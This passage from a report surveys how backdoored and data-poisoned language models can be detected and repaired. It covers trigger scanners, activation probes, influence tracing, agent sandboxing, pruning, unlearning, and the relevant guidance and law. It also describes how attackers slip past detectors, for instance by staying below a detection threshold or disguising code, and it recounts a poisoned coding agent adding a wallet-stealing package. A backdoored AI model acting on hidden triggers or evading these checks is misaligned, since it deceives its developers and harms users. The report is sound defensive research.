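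Many published tests omit the false-alarm rate needed for this calculation. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) reviews 21 evaluations of defences against poisoned search results and finds that 12 don't give the rate at their recommended setting. The review concerns retrieval rather than training data, but the arithmetic is the same. It also shows how a detector can succeed for the wrong reason. Many test attacks added a telltale opening to each poisoned passage. When the researchers deleted it, the share of poisoned passages that one filter missed rose from 19% to 76%, although 93% of the passages still came up in the intended searches.

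### Recovering a trigger from the weights

After training, a defender can search the model itself for a backdoor, but trying every possible trigger takes too long. Testing 24,000 single tokens is manageable, but those tokens form 576 million two-token combinations.

Microsoft researchers found a way to shorten the list. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, exploit the fact that models memorise parts of their training data, and often memorise poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner works in four steps:

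1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model continues with a message of its own, often one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in the results.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary questions and checks for signs of a trigger. The model may process the piece almost separately from the question, become unusually certain of what to write next, or depart sharply from its normal answer.
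4. It tests whether the ten best candidates really change the model's behaviour.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in five. Even a rate of 1% would produce about 21,000 false alarms across the 2.1 million models on Hugging Face.

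A tester needs the model's weights but not the trigger, the training data or a clean copy for comparison. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the tester also needs no knowledge of the harmful behaviour. That is true of the search, but the last step used one score for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so a different payload might need a new score.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs and may miss other types. The scanner cannot examine a commercial model that users reach only through an online service. The test backdoors came from fine-tuning, so the results do not show whether the scanner would find one that a model learned from web pages during pretraining.

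Memorisation may not always be strong enough either. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried to make one of their own backdoored models reveal its training data, but only one of 512 outputs related to the backdoor. They did not run the complete scanner. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found a similar weakness in older detectors, which did much worse when the attacker had trained the backdoor more heavily or more lightly than usual.

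#### Guessing the trigger when the behaviour is known

A tester who knows which bad behaviour to look for can use a simpler search. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models for testing such methods in *ToxScreen*. On each model they searched, they tried the real trigger and about 24,000 random tokens, then ranked these candidates by how often each one produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack.

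This result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers had included the real trigger in the list of candidates. Some models also misbehaved after almost any added word. In one safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger, so the trigger's first-place ranking was meaningless. A tester would still have learned that the model was unsafe to use.

A poisoned model may have no trigger phrase to find. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studied models that insert an attacker's text whenever they perform one kind of task, for example by mentioning a certain place in every short poem they write. A published trigger scanner flagged none of 18 such models. The paper's own method compares the model with the version from before fine-tuning, picks the three tasks on which the two differ most, and looks for words that keep appearing only in the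 newer model's answers.

In tests on 216 poisoned models, the method worked across a range of settings and gave few false alarms. But the tester needs the earlier version, and the poisoned task has to be on a list prepared in advance. The method also raises an alarm only if the new words appear in at least 60% of answers, so an attacker could avoid detection by staying below that level.

### Reading a model's internal activations

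Activations are the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text. A trigger's effect can be visible in them before the model writes anything.

The simplest method is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 test by MacDiarmid and colleagues on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. Their probes ranked a random triggered prompt above a random normal one more than 99% of the time, although the probes' training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. This figure does not measure how many false alarms a given cut-off would produce, which matters for a monitor that checks millions of prompts a day.

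A probe may also detect a backdoor only when the trigger is present. Such a probe is useful for monitoring a deployed model, but anyone testing the model before deployment still has to find prompts that activate the backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried to make hidden triggers easier to find. They trained a second model to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts did not include the trigger, the copy did not learn the hidden behaviour. The group then gave both models 5,180 other prompts and ranked them by how much the two models' activations differed. For one model, whose trigger was an obsessive message about Harry Potter, related prompts ranked far higher than chance would predict.

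The tester does not need to know the trigger, but the second model has to be clean at the start, and the test prompts have to come close to the trigger's subject. In the experiment, the researchers added some related prompts by hand because they expected any large collection to include them. That assumption is reasonable for a subject like Harry Potter but less so for a trigger that is a meaningless string of characters.

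### Tracing an answer to its source

If a model gives a suspicious answer, the developer will want to know which documents caused it. The simplest approach is to search the training data for the same words. The Allen Institute for AI offers such a search for its Olmo models. It finds the source of copied text, but not the sources of an answer that combines several documents or rephrases an idea.

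Bullwinkel and colleagues checked what their backdoored models had memorised by matching each of 6,120 outputs from 12 models with the training example closest in meaning. Among the close matches, the examples that came up most often all contained the trigger. They could check this because they had the training data and had planted the trigger themselves.

A match does not prove that a document caused the answer. Influence methods estimate how much less likely the answer would have been if the model had never seen the document. An exact figure would require retraining the model without it, so the methods use approximations. These require a lot of computation for large models, and they may miss a group of 250 documents that each contribute very little.

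Only someone with the training data can use any of these methods. For most commercial models, that means the developer.

### Limiting what a poisoned model can do

Limits on a deployed model can work even if nobody knows it is poisoned. They also guard against accidental errors and prompt injection.

A code scanner can check a program before anyone runs it, but it needs a rule for the flaw, and an attacker can disguise the code to avoid public rules, as CodeBreaker did. Checking web addresses against lists of known scams would catch many of the programs in the Scam2Prompt audit but would miss new scam sites. Both checks are fast and take few resources, so they are worth using despite these gaps.

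The most useful limits on an agent restrict what it can access. Suppose a poisoned agent is asked to set up a recipe site and writes a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server. If the agent runs in an isolated environment that can connect only to approved servers, the download fails. If it has no password for the company's backups, it cannot delete them.

An approved server can still host something malicious. A list of approved servers that includes a public package library would not have stopped the coding agent that added a wallet-stealing package to a cryptocurrency project. Asking a person to approve every command also works less well when there are fifty a day, because people stop reading them. It makes more sense to require approval only for commands that delete data, spend money, install software or use a password.

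No study described in this report has measured how much these limits reduce the damage from a poisoned model.

### What a developer can repair

Retraining from scratch on clean data is the most reliable repair, but it is expensive, and the developer first has to know which documents to remove. If the poisoned data entered late in training, the developer can return to a copy of the model saved before that point, but this does not help if poisoned documents were scattered through pretraining from the beginning.

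Further training on clean data costs less, but its results vary. In the study of planted web comments, the smallest model kept about 40% of its planted preference for one company after instruction training, and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. But in the command-line agents, clean fine-tuning made one backdoor much more effective. A developer therefore has to test for the behaviour again after further training.

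Training against a suspected backdoor carries another risk. *Sleeper Agents* searched for prompts that produced the bad behaviour and trained the model to behave well on them. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, this made the backdoors harder to detect.

A developer can also prune the model, which means removing part of it. Hughes and colleagues deleted half of the models' attention heads, the components that connect different parts of a text. Backdoors that switched off refusals then worked about 10% of the time instead of 21%, and the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made the models' tone hostile were harder to remove. Under the heaviest pruning, they worked more often than before, even though the models' knowledge scores fell to the level of guessing.

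More precise removal may be possible if the trigger is known. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports experiments on models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers split the models' activations into features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off other features suppressed the switch.

Unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain documents, usually by adjusting the weights so that the model is less likely to produce their content. It does not solve the detection problem, because the developer has to identify the documents first. A model may also stop repeating a poisoned document but keep the behaviour it learned from it. The only sure test is to compare the model with one retrained without the documents, but developers use unlearning to avoid that retraining.

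### Do existing pipelines already protect models?

*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) argues that real attacks are much harder than most experiments suggest. Researchers usually assume that the attacker can change the training data. According to the paper, developers in practice control their data carefully, remove unsafe and low-quality text, and supervise the creation of fine-tuning examples. An attacker who gets past these checks still cannot control the later stages of training, which may overwrite the poison.

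They are right that in nearly all the studies in this report, the researchers put the poison into the dataset themselves. The argument about later stages also has support, because clean training weakened several backdoors and most of the effect of the planted comments.

The evidence that careful cleaning works is less convincing. He and colleagues use Meta's Llama models as their example of thorough filtering, but DFRLab found that an RT propaganda article got past the filters for Llama 3.1. The tests with web comments and Poison Fountain's code, both published after He and colleagues' paper, suggest that standard public filters do little to stop well-formatted falsehoods. Large companies may have better private filters, but outsiders cannot test them.

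He and colleagues also point out that large developers rarely disclose their training data. This makes an attack harder to plan, because the attacker cannot check whether a page was included. But secrecy may hinder the people investigating an attack more than the attacker, who can post thousands of comments without knowing which will survive. An outside researcher who suspects poisoning cannot search the data for those comments.

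The lack of known cases is hard to interpret because public catalogues such as MITRE's depend on what companies and researchers choose to report. A company would have little reason to announce that it had found and removed 300 poisoned documents, and it couldn't report any it had missed. The public knows about the false spam reports to Gmail because a Google employee chose to write about them. The record is consistent with very few attacks, many failed attacks, or some attacks that nobody noticed.

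He and colleagues conclude that researchers have not shown how an attacker would get access to the data, and they call for more realistic tests. They do not claim that models are safe. The work on web comments has since provided one such test for pretraining. Their objection still applies to the private data used in post-training, except where developers collect examples from the public.

### What guidance and law ask for

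In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *AI Data Security* with the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends using reliable sources, keeping provenance records, checking data with hashes and digital signatures, restricting access, and watching for anomalies. It covers poisoning through expired domains and through edits timed to be captured in a dataset snapshot. It is written mainly for government bodies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, and creates no legal duties.

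The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary too. It gives developers a common vocabulary and describes known defences, including data cleaning, trigger reconstruction and hash checks, along with their limits. It does not set a minimum level of protection.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding and explicitly mentions data poisoning. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attempts to manipulate training data or pretrained components. Providers, the companies that develop a high-risk system or put it on the market under their own name, must meet these requirements.

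The EU has postponed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A general chatbot or coding assistant is not normally high-risk, so Article 15 would not cover most of the models in this report. For the systems it does cover, it does not set required tests or a minimum amount of poisoned data that a filter must catch.
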